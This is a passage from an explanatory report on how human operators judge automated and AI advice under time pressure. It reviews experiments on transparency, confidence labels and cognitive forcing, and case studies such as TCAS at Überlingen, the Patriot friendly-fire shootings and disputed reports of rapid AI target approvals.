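*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), by the same team, describes a doctor whose decision aid predicts with 95 per cent accuracy whether patients will be readmitted to hospital. She has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

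Suppose she has 1,000 patients, 100 of them elderly. She knows where the old version fails and decides correctly whenever she checks, so its 50 errors do no harm. The new version makes only 20 errors, but if they all concern elderly patients, she will follow every one.

The researchers tested this with 150 rounds of the Marvin game, raising Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent halfway through. People did better after the update if it introduced no new errors, but if it did, they did worse than people whose Marvin had stayed at 80 per cent.

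This is unsurprising given the payoffs, which made knowing where Marvin failed worth far more than five points of accuracy. A person who knows exactly where the 80 per cent version fails earns 3.2 cents per round on average, compared with one cent for a person who accepts everything from the 85 per cent version.

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned:

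compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

They retrained simple models that predicted reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, using 5,000 examples instead of 200. Every model improved, but compatibility was only 40 to 76 per cent. Penalising new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy. Few updates use 25 times as much data, so these figures may overstate the disruption from an ordinary update.

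Compatibility also sets a minimum for the new version's reliability, equal to the old version's reliability multiplied by the compatibility. If the old version was 99.5 per cent reliable on routine cases and compatibility there is 99 per cent, the new version is at least 98.5 per cent reliable on them. If the old version was 67 per cent reliable on edge cases and compatibility there is 80 per cent, the minimum is only 53 per cent.

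### Telling people about an aid's limits

Learning from mistakes is slow, and the mistakes can do harm, so developers could tell operators where an aid fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes showing users how an AI performs on particular groups of cases.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to choose which weaknesses to teach. Coverage is the share of the aid's errors that fall in a group of cases. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. In the face-matching example, old photographs account for eight of the aid's ten errors, so their coverage is 80 per cent. With eight wrong answers and twelve right ones, their error ratio is 0.67, above the researchers' cut-off of 0.5.

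There may be less to teach operators about the errors of better aids. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five groups above the cut-off, covering 38 per cent of its errors, while the stronger GPT-4o had one, covering 11 per cent. Both models are now old, but if the pattern holds, a short list of warnings will miss most of a good aid's mistakes.

The researchers also asked 20 people, recruited from doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use GPT-3.5 Turbo for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then taught the participants about the model's strengths and weaknesses and asked again. Eighteen people became better at predicting when the model would fail. Prediction accuracy rose from 60 to 92 per cent on elementary mathematics but fell from 64 to 12 per cent on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied what they had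 been taught to questions it did not fit. The study had no untaught group and used the same questions both times, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

An earlier study using the same descriptions found no improvement in people's final answers. Stringham and colleagues point out that knowing the model will probably fail doesn't help someone who can't answer the question either. Hurried operators are often in this position, and if the aid is still more accurate than they are, they should follow it despite the warning.

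Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested a warning with 418 members of the British public. Each person saw a real AI's predictions about whether 15 skin lesions were melanoma, with a score for how familiar each image was to the AI and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was. They had no deadline and did not have to make a diagnosis.

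The researchers gave five groups different introductions. One group saw no example predictions, one saw confident examples, one saw unconfident examples, and one saw an example of each. The fifth group saw one of each, plus a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the AI's answer a lot.

People who got the warning trusted the predictions about six points more than people who saw no examples. Their trust did not differ significantly from that of the group that saw one of each without the warning, so the warning may have had no effect. People's trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they never learned which predictions were right.

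Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what the introductions told them. Each person saw one of five sets of cases, and the set explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how far trust ratings were from the AI's measured performance. The introductions explained another 3 per cent. But most of the performance measures were calculated separately for each set, so the distances would have differed between sets even if everyone had given identical ratings. The set and the introduction explained similar shares of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, about 6 and 5 per cent.

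### Widening and narrowing reliance in stages

An organisation can extend its reliance on an aid one kind of case at a time. Operators have to be able to recognise each kind in a second or two, as they can with old and recent photographs. The organisation should also measure its staff's unaided accuracy on each kind.

The aid can then run in the background while staff work as before and nobody sees its answers (shadow running). Kelly and colleagues ran the mammography AI this way and so discovered its high recall rate before it could affect any patients. Shadow running quickly shows how often an aid and its operators disagree, but finding out who was right can take much longer. Kelly and colleagues had to judge the AI by its recall rate at first because they did not yet have follow-up results.

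Rare cases may take too long to turn up, so the organisation can add test cases with known answers. At a border post, volunteers could present old photographs of themselves or photographs of people who look like them. Such tests can also show whether operators are still checking, as Anthropic's planted commands did, but they cover only the edge cases that somebody thought of.

Before seeing any results, the organisation should decide what results it will require. Suppose it lets officers follow the aid by default on old photographs once there is a 95 per cent chance that the aid is more accurate than they are. Officers are right on 75 per cent of old photographs when they have time and 55 per cent when they are in a hurry.

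| Aid's record on old photographs | Chance that it beats an officer with time | Chance that it beats an officer in a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 37% | 74% |
| 12 of 20 | 6% | 66% |
| 18 of 20 | 93% | 99.9% |
| 27 of 30 | 97% | over 99.9% |

(These figures use the uniform prior.)

A record of 18 out of 20 is good enough for officers in a hurry, but not quite for officers with time. Until the aid passes, officers could answer before seeing its advice, then look again if it disagrees. If the chance falls below 5 per cent, the post could stop showing the advice for that kind of case. The post should fix the review dates in advance, because checking after every case gives a mediocre aid more opportunities to pass by luck. Where a single mistake could be disastrous, one failure may justify narrowing reliance on the aid until someone has explained it.

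Kelly and colleagues set a target that the AI's recall rate should be at most two percentage points above that of the first human readers. After about two weeks, the AI's rate was well above this at both screening services, so they raised the score above which it flagged a case. Its recall rate then fell to 6.7 per cent at one service and 10 per cent at the other, while the human rate was 4.7 per cent at both. This just met the target at the first service but missed it by more than three points at the second.

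After an update, the organisation should start a new record and run its stored test cases through both versions, which immediately gives a compatibility score for each kind of case. Officers can continue much as before where the answers have hardly changed, but where many have changed, the aid should go back to shadow running. Officers also need to know why, because they formed their habits with the old version. A new camera requires the same checks because it can change an aid's errors even when the software stays the same.

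## Which designs help operators judge advice quickly?

Even when an organisation has settled which kinds of case a decision aid may handle, operators have only seconds to judge each answer. Designers have tried to help them by explaining the advice, showing how confident the aid is, warning operators whose trust seems misplaced, shifting time to doubtful cases, making operators think before they accept the advice, and training them on the aid's failures. Under a deadline, any of these can also do harm by taking up time and attention. Few experiments have measured whether the benefits outweigh the harm, because most set one generous time limit or none.

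### Showing how the aid reached its advice

A transparent display shows the reasons behind an aid's advice and what the aid predicts will happen if the operator follows it. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) tested whether such a display helps people in a hurry. Their experiment, mentioned earlier, gave people 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission.

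Time pressure increased participants' workload and errors. Transparency improved their accuracy but did not reduce the effect of time pressure. Suppose, with invented figures, that hurrying lowers accuracy from 85 to 80 per cent with a plain display. A transparent display might raise these figures to 89 and 84 per cent, so hurried operators would do better with it, but hurrying would still lower their accuracy by five points.

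In a similar experiment, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students up to 25 seconds to choose the best vehicle for each mission, with advice from an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. The choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and conditions along the route, such as rain. The plain display showed only how heavily the aid weighted each factor. The transparent display also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor and how it had calculated the scores.

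| Per 100 missions | Plain display | Transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice (out of 75) | 64.5 | 68 |
| Rejected wrong advice (out of 25) | 18 | 18 |
| Right decisions | 82.5 | 86.5 |
| Average time for a right decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |

(The first three rows follow from the rates that Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report.)

With the transparent display, participants accepted more correct advice but did not reject more wrong advice, even though the display exposed the aid's mistakes. For example, if the aid had not accounted for rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from the graph. Participants could notice this only by comparing the graph with the map, which they may seldom have done. The graph may also have made some wrong advice more convincing, which would offset its help in catching other mistakes.

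Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) pooled six experiments with this task in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* and found the same pattern. Transparency sped up correct decisions, lowered workload and led people to accept correct advice more often, but it did not help them reject wrong advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes an earlier meta-analysis in which transparency improved accuracy and speed and made people depend more on automation.

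People may check an aid's advice less often because it comes with an explanation. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023), participants could check an aid's advice with a calculator for a small financial penalty. Those with the more transparent aid checked less often, and their decisions were no more accurate.

Transparency therefore seems to help mainly by reducing underreliance. This is useful when the aid performs much better than its operators, but it would do little to protect them if the aid started to fail.

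Transparency saved only one second per decision, which also helps explain why it did not make up for time pressure. With 25 seconds available, people using the plain display took almost 12 seconds on average, so a 12-second limit would cut many decisions short.

Transparent displays can also add to operators' workload. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 US Army aviators do four simulated flying tasks at once, with automation that could take over some of the work when their workload changed. Displays that showed the automation's state and reasons increased the aviators' workload and made them worse at multitasking and monitoring systems. The aviators understood the situation better with the plainer displays. Transparency did not significantly increase their trust, but letting them choose when to hand over a task did.

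In the vehicle experiments, the transparent display did part of the arithmetic for participants, who had no other tasks. The aviators' display instead explained why the automation was taking over a task, which gave them more to read while they were busy with other tasks. A border officer's display would be more useful if it marked the part of the face that doesn't match than if it described how the software works.

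Vogl and colleagues recommend plain displays by default, with explanations on demand or only in certain phases of flight. This should limit the extra workload, but it may not improve decisions. When Tatasciore and colleagues let people choose between the plain and transparent displays on each mission, they chose the transparent one 41 per cent of the time, and did so more often when the mission seemed difficult. They were no more accurate than when they had no choice of display.

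### Showing how confident the aid is

A confidence label takes less time to read than an explanation. In principle, it also shows how likely the aid is to be right about this case, which is what operators most need to know.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft gave about half of their participants a confidence label with each recommendation. Advice marked "highly confident" was right 90 per cent of the time and advice marked "somewhat confident" 60 per cent. Participants knew these figures. The labels made no significant difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust. People made about 85 right decisions per 100 missions with the labels and 84 without them.

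They did use the labels, though:

| | "Highly confident" | "Somewhat confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 91% | 87% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 64% | 74% |
| Average time for a right decision | 10.3 s | 12.0 s |

When the aid was less confident, people took longer and rejected more advice, both bad and good. The reverse happened when it was highly confident, and the gains and losses roughly balanced out.

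Participants with the labels also scored close to what they could have achieved by always following the rule for disagreements. Participants had been right on about 83 per cent of practice missions without the aid, so under that rule they should have followed the aid when it was 90 per cent reliable and their own judgement when it was 60 per cent reliable. Always doing so would give a score of about 86.5 per cent, less than two percentage points above the score with the labels.

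Labels can help more when they separate good advice from bad more sharply. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft contrast their results with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. The aid's high-confidence advice was right 89 per cent of the time, and its low-confidence advice only 25 per cent. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence were less prone to automation bias. Some said they always rejected low-confidence advice, which was reasonable because it was usually wrong, but meant they also rejected the quarter that was right.

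A more recent experiment seems to show a much larger benefit. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points from first to final answer when the AI's confidence was "well calibrated", but by only two points when it was "miscalibrated".

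Fregosi and colleagues defined calibration unusually, case by case. They counted a label as calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and as miscalibrated otherwise. Calibration usually describes a whole set of predictions, so if an aid's highly confident advice is right nine times in ten, the label is well calibrated even in the tenth case, which their definition would count as miscalibrated. An aid could avoid such cases only if it could detect all its errors, and then there would be little reason to show operators the wrong advice.

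The 20 points therefore include the benefit of getting any advice at all, because every participant's advice came with confidence labels, so they don't measure what an organisation would gain by calibrating its aid. The experiment does show that people follow confident advice, right or wrong, as they did in the vehicle experiment.

The effect was probably larger with the puzzles because people could not check the AI's answers. In a pilot study, participants working alone solved only about 26 per cent of the puzzles, barely better than guessing, so the label was one of the few clues people had. It was a poor clue, since it matched the AI's correctness on eight puzzles and contradicted it on seven, while the other five had medium confidence. People choosing vehicles could usually work out the answer themselves, so they needed the label less.

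Hurried operators may be more like the puzzle solvers, because they don't have time to check. If so, a confidence label would influence them more than it influenced the students with 25 seconds, which could help or harm their decisions. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft similarly suggest that labels may help people doing another task at the same time. Neither experiment compared different deadlines, so this is a guess.

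More detailed confidence displays do not necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people a chatbot's answers, half of them wrong, to eight hard medical questions. Some participants saw the chatbot's uncertainty about the whole answer, some about each step of its reasoning and some about each word. Marking uncertain words made people agree with the chatbot more, and marking uncertain steps made them less likely to check its answers elsewhere. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. An operator with only a few seconds would also have no time to read the more detailed ones.

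### Warning people that their trust is misplaced

Software can also estimate how much an operator trusts an aid and warn them if their trust seems too high or too low. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), a study from the University of Western Australia, tested this with the vehicle task. When participants' trust was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. The messages did not make participants' use of the aid more accurate or add to the benefit of a transparent display.

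Such a message does not identify which advice is wrong or make operators better at finding out. An operator with a deadline may not be able to follow it, since spending extra time on one case leaves less for the others.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a more elaborate system around a chatbot for hiring, legal and financial tasks. It repeatedly calculates

gap = estimated human trust − estimated machine trustworthiness

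with both estimates on a scale from 0 to 1. If the gap rises above a threshold, a warning reminds the person to verify the output. If it falls below minus the threshold, a message reassures them that the system generally performs well. The thresholds were 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring.

The human estimate depended mostly on whether the participant accepted the chatbot's latest response, and partly on the ratings they gave after each response. The machine estimate was based on a hidden observer's scores for flaws and corrections. In one legal session, two flaws lowered the machine estimate to 0.49 while the human estimate was 0.88. The gap of about 0.38 was far above the threshold. After the participant saw the flawed response, the human estimate fell to 0.65 and the gap shrank to 0.16.

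The warnings alone seem to have had little effect. Fifteen people used the system over 144 steps. On 26 steps, the system detected too much trust and displayed only the warning. On 21 of those, the estimate of human trust did not change. Corrections to the chatbot's response narrowed the gap between human trust and the machine's trustworthiness all six times when trust was too high. This was partly by design, because the system counted every correction as evidence that the machine was trustworthy.

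Ding and colleagues built the system to expose design problems, not to measure whether it improves decisions. One problem was that the machine estimate started at 0.925, the chatbot model's score on a general knowledge test, so all 15 sessions opened with the system finding that the participant trusted the chatbot too little, even though the chatbot had not yet done anything. The estimate also changed before the participant saw the response, so the system could record overtrust in someone who had not yet had a chance to notice a flaw in it.

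An officer with ten seconds per traveller can't rate the aid after each one, and few border posts could supply an observer. A single overall gap would also miss the second part of calibration. An officer who always trusts the earlier face-matching aid at 0.9 would have an overall gap of zero and get no warning, even though the gap on old photographs is 0.3.

### Giving doubtful cases more time

Rastogi and colleagues treat the division of time between cases as an allocation problem. If an aid's confidence divides the cases into doubtful and confident ones, the team's average accuracy is

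(share doubtful × accuracy on doubtful cases) + (share confident × accuracy on confident cases)

Each accuracy depends on how long the person gets for that kind of case. The total time is fixed, so

(share doubtful × seconds per doubtful case) + (share confident × seconds per confident case) = average seconds per case

Suppose extra time makes people less likely to follow the aid, which raises accuracy when the aid's confidence is low and lowers it when its confidence is high. Rastogi and colleagues prove that the best policy is then to give high-confidence cases the minimum time and low-confidence cases all the rest. For example, if half the cases are low-confidence and the time per case averages 17.5 seconds with a minimum of 10, each low-confidence case gets 25 seconds.

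A later experiment tested these times with 479 people, using the same student-prediction task as the first but with 40 students. The AI was right on 60 per cent of them. Participants could see three facts that the AI lacked, so they had something to add. One group worked without the AI and had 25 seconds per student. The other four groups saw the AI's prediction and each had an average of about 17.5 seconds per student.

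| How participants got their time | Right, all students | Right when the AI was wrong and doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every student | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| 25 seconds when the AI was doubtful, otherwise 10 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| As above, with the AI's confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |
| No AI, 25 seconds for every student | 61.9% | 61.8% |

Shifting time to doubtful cases helped only when participants also saw a label that said whether the AI's confidence was low or high. Even then, it helped only with doubtful predictions that were wrong, and the overall differences between the four groups with the AI were not significant. No group saw the label without the change in timing, so the label alone may have caused the improvement.

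Judging from the reported accuracies, the AI's predictions were both low-confidence and wrong for ten of the 40 students. The overall gain was bound to be small, because an improvement of seven percentage points on ten students is less than one extra right answer. The last row is more troubling, because people without the AI scored 18 percentage points higher on these students than the best assisted group. Twenty-five seconds was enough time to reach the right answer, but the AI's prediction still led people away from it.

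The policy also had an unexpected drawback. Participants who got more time on doubtful cases without knowing why agreed with the AI's confident predictions 84 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent in the groups with equal or random times. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that spending so long on the AI's weakest predictions made it look worse than it was.

An interface may not need to enforce the times. In the vehicle experiment by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, the label alone led people to spend about 1.7 seconds longer on missions where the aid was only somewhat confident. With or without enforcement, the approach requires a steady flow of cases, some of which can wait. It doesn't help a controller facing one urgent conflict, and it leaves operators less time to catch mistakes the aid makes with high confidence.

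### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a person's quick response so they have to think the case through. Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and pauses for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with AI advice: a 30-second wait before the advice appeared, a button that people had to press to see it, and a request for their own answer before they saw it, which is the advice-second order discussed earlier.

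The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrates. The simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly in 75 per cent of the meals. For comparison, some participants saw the AI's advice and explanation at once, and others had no AI.

| Choosing the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
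| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by a quarter but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. People did 19 points better with them when the AI was wrong, which alone should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points, so they must have lost almost as much when the AI was right. The figures suggest that accuracy on meals where the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much more harm it does to follow wrong advice than to reject right advice.

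People also rated the forcing designs as more complex and tended to like and trust the AI less in the designs that best protected them from its errors. In the full task of removing one ingredient and choosing its replacement, this protection was significant only among people who enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

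Buçinca and colleagues did not set a deadline, so their results may not hold under one. A 30-second wait is impossible for an officer with ten seconds per traveller. A three-second wait would be possible, but it would shift three seconds from weighing the advice to studying the case. The experiments on decision time suggest that people with less time to reconsider may keep their first answers. If a design relies on a button, hurried people may not press it, as happened with the missile-planning software. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the slowest.

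### Training people on failures

Training adds no step to the decision itself. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults for which the system raised no alarm. The others were only told that it might fail.

Experiencing the missed alarms made people monitor the plant more carefully and overlook fewer faults the system had not reported (omission errors). It did not make them check the system's diagnoses more carefully or follow fewer wrong ones (commission errors). With only 24 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on commission errors, but the pattern makes sense because people learned to guard against the kind of failure they had seen.

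For a face-matching aid, this suggests that training should include both impostors the aid accepts and honest travellers it flags, using the kinds of photograph on which it makes those mistakes. Officers would also need to practise at the speed of a real queue, because careful checking takes time and officers who learned it without time pressure may drop it when rushed.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) are more pessimistic. Their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as novices. This fits the findings that commission errors did not change and that messages telling people to check failed. Even if training cannot prevent the bias, it can still reduce some errors, as it did with missed alarms.

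### Time costs and evidence under pressure

Only two of these remedies have been tested in experiments that varied how much time people had. The ratings in the table reflect whether the evidence comes from people under time pressure, not how well the remedy worked without a deadline.

| Remedy | Time per case | Evidence under time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent display | Saved about 1 second in the vehicle task, but raised workload for busy aviators | Moderate: more accurate decisions in an experiment with 25- and 12-second limits, but no smaller loss from hurrying |
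| Confidence label | Almost none | Weak: no overall benefit with a 25-second limit, and no test of shorter ones |
| Messages about misplaced trust | Time to read the message and recheck the case | Very weak: no gain in accuracy, and no comparison of deadlines |
| More time for doubtful cases | None on average; 7.5 seconds moved from each confident case to each doubtful one | Moderate: with a confidence label, better decisions on doubtful errors, but no significant overall gain |
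| Cognitive forcing | Up to 30 seconds for a wait | None: less overreliance without a deadline, but no overall gain |
| Training on failures | None for the training itself, but checking takes time | Very weak: fewer missed faults among people with several tasks, but no fewer wrong diagnoses followed |

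## How do cockpits, emergency services and armed forces handle it?

With all the remedies in that table, the operator still has to judge each piece of advice. An organisation can instead decide in advance how far people should rely on a system, so that they don't have to make that judgement under time pressure. Airlines do this with collision warnings, while ambulance crews and security analysts mostly decide for themselves.

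| Workplace | Time to decide | What settles whether people follow the system |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner with a collision warning | 5 seconds to begin the manoeuvre | A written rule to follow it |
| Patriot air defence battery, 2003 | About a minute | The crew, trained to trust the system |
| Military approval of AI-suggested targets | As little as 20 seconds, in disputed reports | The approving officer |
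| Ambulance | Depends on the patient | The clinician, within medical protocols |
| Security operations centre | Depends on how many alerts are waiting | The analyst |

### A warning that pilots must obey

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. The current version, TCAS II, follows fixed rules and does not learn from data, so it is automation rather than AI in the modern sense. If another aircraft may come too close, TCAS announces "traffic, traffic". If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend".

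Pilots usually get this advisory 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft are closest, according to *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, and EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation. Pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds and normally reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second).

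Suppose a level aircraft gets a "descend" advisory 25 seconds before its closest point to another aircraft. A pilot who starts descending after five seconds, and accelerates as the guidance expects, will be about 460 feet lower by then, compared with about 335 feet for one who starts after ten seconds. Each extra second the pilot spends weighing the advice reduces the separation by 25 feet.

European law therefore leaves pilots little choice. *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, which the UK's Civil Aviation Authority also publishes, requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and forbids them from ever manoeuvring the opposite way. They may disregard it only if following it would endanger the aircraft. Stall warnings and warnings of approaching ground, for example, take precedence. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller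 must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

TCAS gets priority partly because its information is better. It reassesses the threat every second, while a controller's radar updates more slowly and, according to FlightGlobal, is less accurate, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

The other reason is that when both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two systems coordinate their advisories so that one crew climbs and the other descends. *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* points out that a pilot who obeys a contrary instruction from the controller completely negates this coordination. The earlier rule for disagreements compared only the accuracy of the operator and the aid, but here the right choice also depends on what the other crew is doing. Each crew can count on the other only if both always follow the advisory.

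Following an unnecessary advisory also has fairly minor consequences, usually an altitude change of a few hundred feet and some disruption for the controller. IATA and EUROCONTROL estimate that TCAS II cuts the risk of a mid-air collision to about a fifth, although it could in rare circumstances contribute to one.

### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on both aircraft. The timeline below comes mainly from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, and from Learmount's FlightGlobal account of the Tupolev crew's actions.

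| Seconds before the collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | | Controller tells the crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend"; the crew complies | TCAS: "climb"; the crew keeps descending |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the instruction |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 13 | Crew tells the controller about its descent | |
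| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb" |

The Tupolev crew noticed the conflict. One said the system's advisory was to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. They had already begun to descend when the advisory came, and the controller's second call, which he made without knowing about either advisory, may have confirmed their decision.

The accident had causes beyond one crew's distrust of automation. BFU found that the controller had noticed the danger too late, and that the air navigation company had for years tolerated having one controller work alone at night while the other rested. It also found that the published rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Yet according to the investigators' report, as quoted by FlightGlobal, the system's design allowed for no response to an advisory except following it. The crew had seconds to decide whether the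 controller or TCAS took priority, which the authorities should have settled beforehand.

### How often pilots comply

A clear rule does not guarantee that pilots carry it out well. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used two methods to judge pilots' responses to 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. The data came from a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. The results below are from *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the study.

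| | Strict method | Lenient method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, after 8 seconds | 38% | 55% |
| Followed, after 12 seconds | 55% | 54% |
| Moved the opposite way, after 8 seconds | 34% | 1% |
| Moved the opposite way, after 12 seconds | 17% | 1% |

The strict method checks only whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed. The lenient one allows the pilot five seconds to react and then a normal rate of acceleration. The choice of method greatly affects the count of opposite responses. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS tells the pilot to descend. A pilot who follows the guidance exactly will still be climbing at about 550 feet per minute after eight seconds, which the strict method counts as an opposite response. Michalski and Drozdowski think this method may overcount such responses, so the figure of 34 per cent is probably far too high.

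Compliance was still poor by either method. For plain "climb" and "descend" advisories it never exceeded 33 per cent, even after 16 seconds. But many of the pilots who did not comply were not overriding the system. By the lenient method, a further 31 per cent of all responses after eight seconds were in the right direction but too weak. In the remaining 14 per cent or so, pilots did nothing noticeable, overdid the manoeuvre or went the wrong way.

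*TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, who reported a similar figure, saying they had not followed 15 per cent of advisories. The most common reason, in 45 per cent of these cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. This resembles the "broken leg" cases described earlier, in which a person has information the system lacks. However, the pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and the European regulator, EASA, warns crews against disregarding an advisory because of what they see. US guidance was more permissive, at least in 2012. According to NBAA (2012), the business aviation association, it let pilots disregard an advisory once they had definitely identified the other aircraft by sight, and pilots complied with roughly 65 to 70 per cent of advisories that required a manoeuvre.

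Pilots see too few advisories to learn to respond well from experience alone. The European recordings covered more than nine million flight hours and 1,256 initial advisories, or about one per 7,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would see one roughly every nine years. IATA and EUROCONTROL therefore recommend including surprise advisories in simulator training and reviewing flight data after every real one. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre while the crew monitors it. This addresses weak and late responses better than reminding pilots of the rule again.

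### The Patriot shootings

Trusting a system by default is much more dangerous when a false alarm can kill. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed all three people in them. Patriot is an air defence system that tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles, and it can fire automatically or on the crew's order. In March, a battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado returning to base for a missile that homes in on radar. In April, the system misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

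In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and the aircraft had not answered the battery's electronic request to identify itself. Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They practised against generic threats and spent little time learning to recognise false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. More time would therefore have improved the system's advice as well as the crew's judgement of it.

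In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, made similar criticisms. It found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that operators had been taught to trust its software. This approach was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq, Patriots engaged nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If a system misread one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would give about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its missile warnings would be about friendly aircraft.

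The board recommended giving operators more control. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the shootings for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that this would not be enough. Crews had mostly practised routine drills and needed much deeper training before they could judge when the system was wrong. His argument fits the experiments described earlier, in which people who were told to check advice more carefully did not get better at spotting errors.

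### Approving targets that AI suggests

The most disputed reports about review times concern Israel's war in Gaza. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), citing Human Rights Watch and the journalist Yuval Abraham, describes officers who took as little as 20 seconds to approve a system's outputs, mainly checking a demographic characteristic. Abraham's report, which +972 Magazine published in April 2024, relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a system called Lavender marked people as suspected militants and was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and that they often checked only that the target was a man.

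The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement to *The Guardian* that month, it said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that it was lawful under international law and military directives. It did not say how long these examinations took. Without records of those decisions, outsiders can't establish how common 20-second approvals were.

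If the officers' account is accurate, checking only that a target was male could have caught very few errors. Suppose ten of 100 suggested targets are wrong, and nine of those ten are men. The check would remove one error and leave nine. An officer who had ten minutes but checked only the target's sex would do no better, so what officers check matters as much as how long they have to check it.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command said that AI tools had cut some work from hours or days to seconds, but that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. We can't tell from his statement how long those humans had for each target, or how often they rejected one. We can't infer either from the laboratory drone-strike experiments described earlier, because their participants faced simple simulated scenes instead of intelligence files.

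### Ambulance crews

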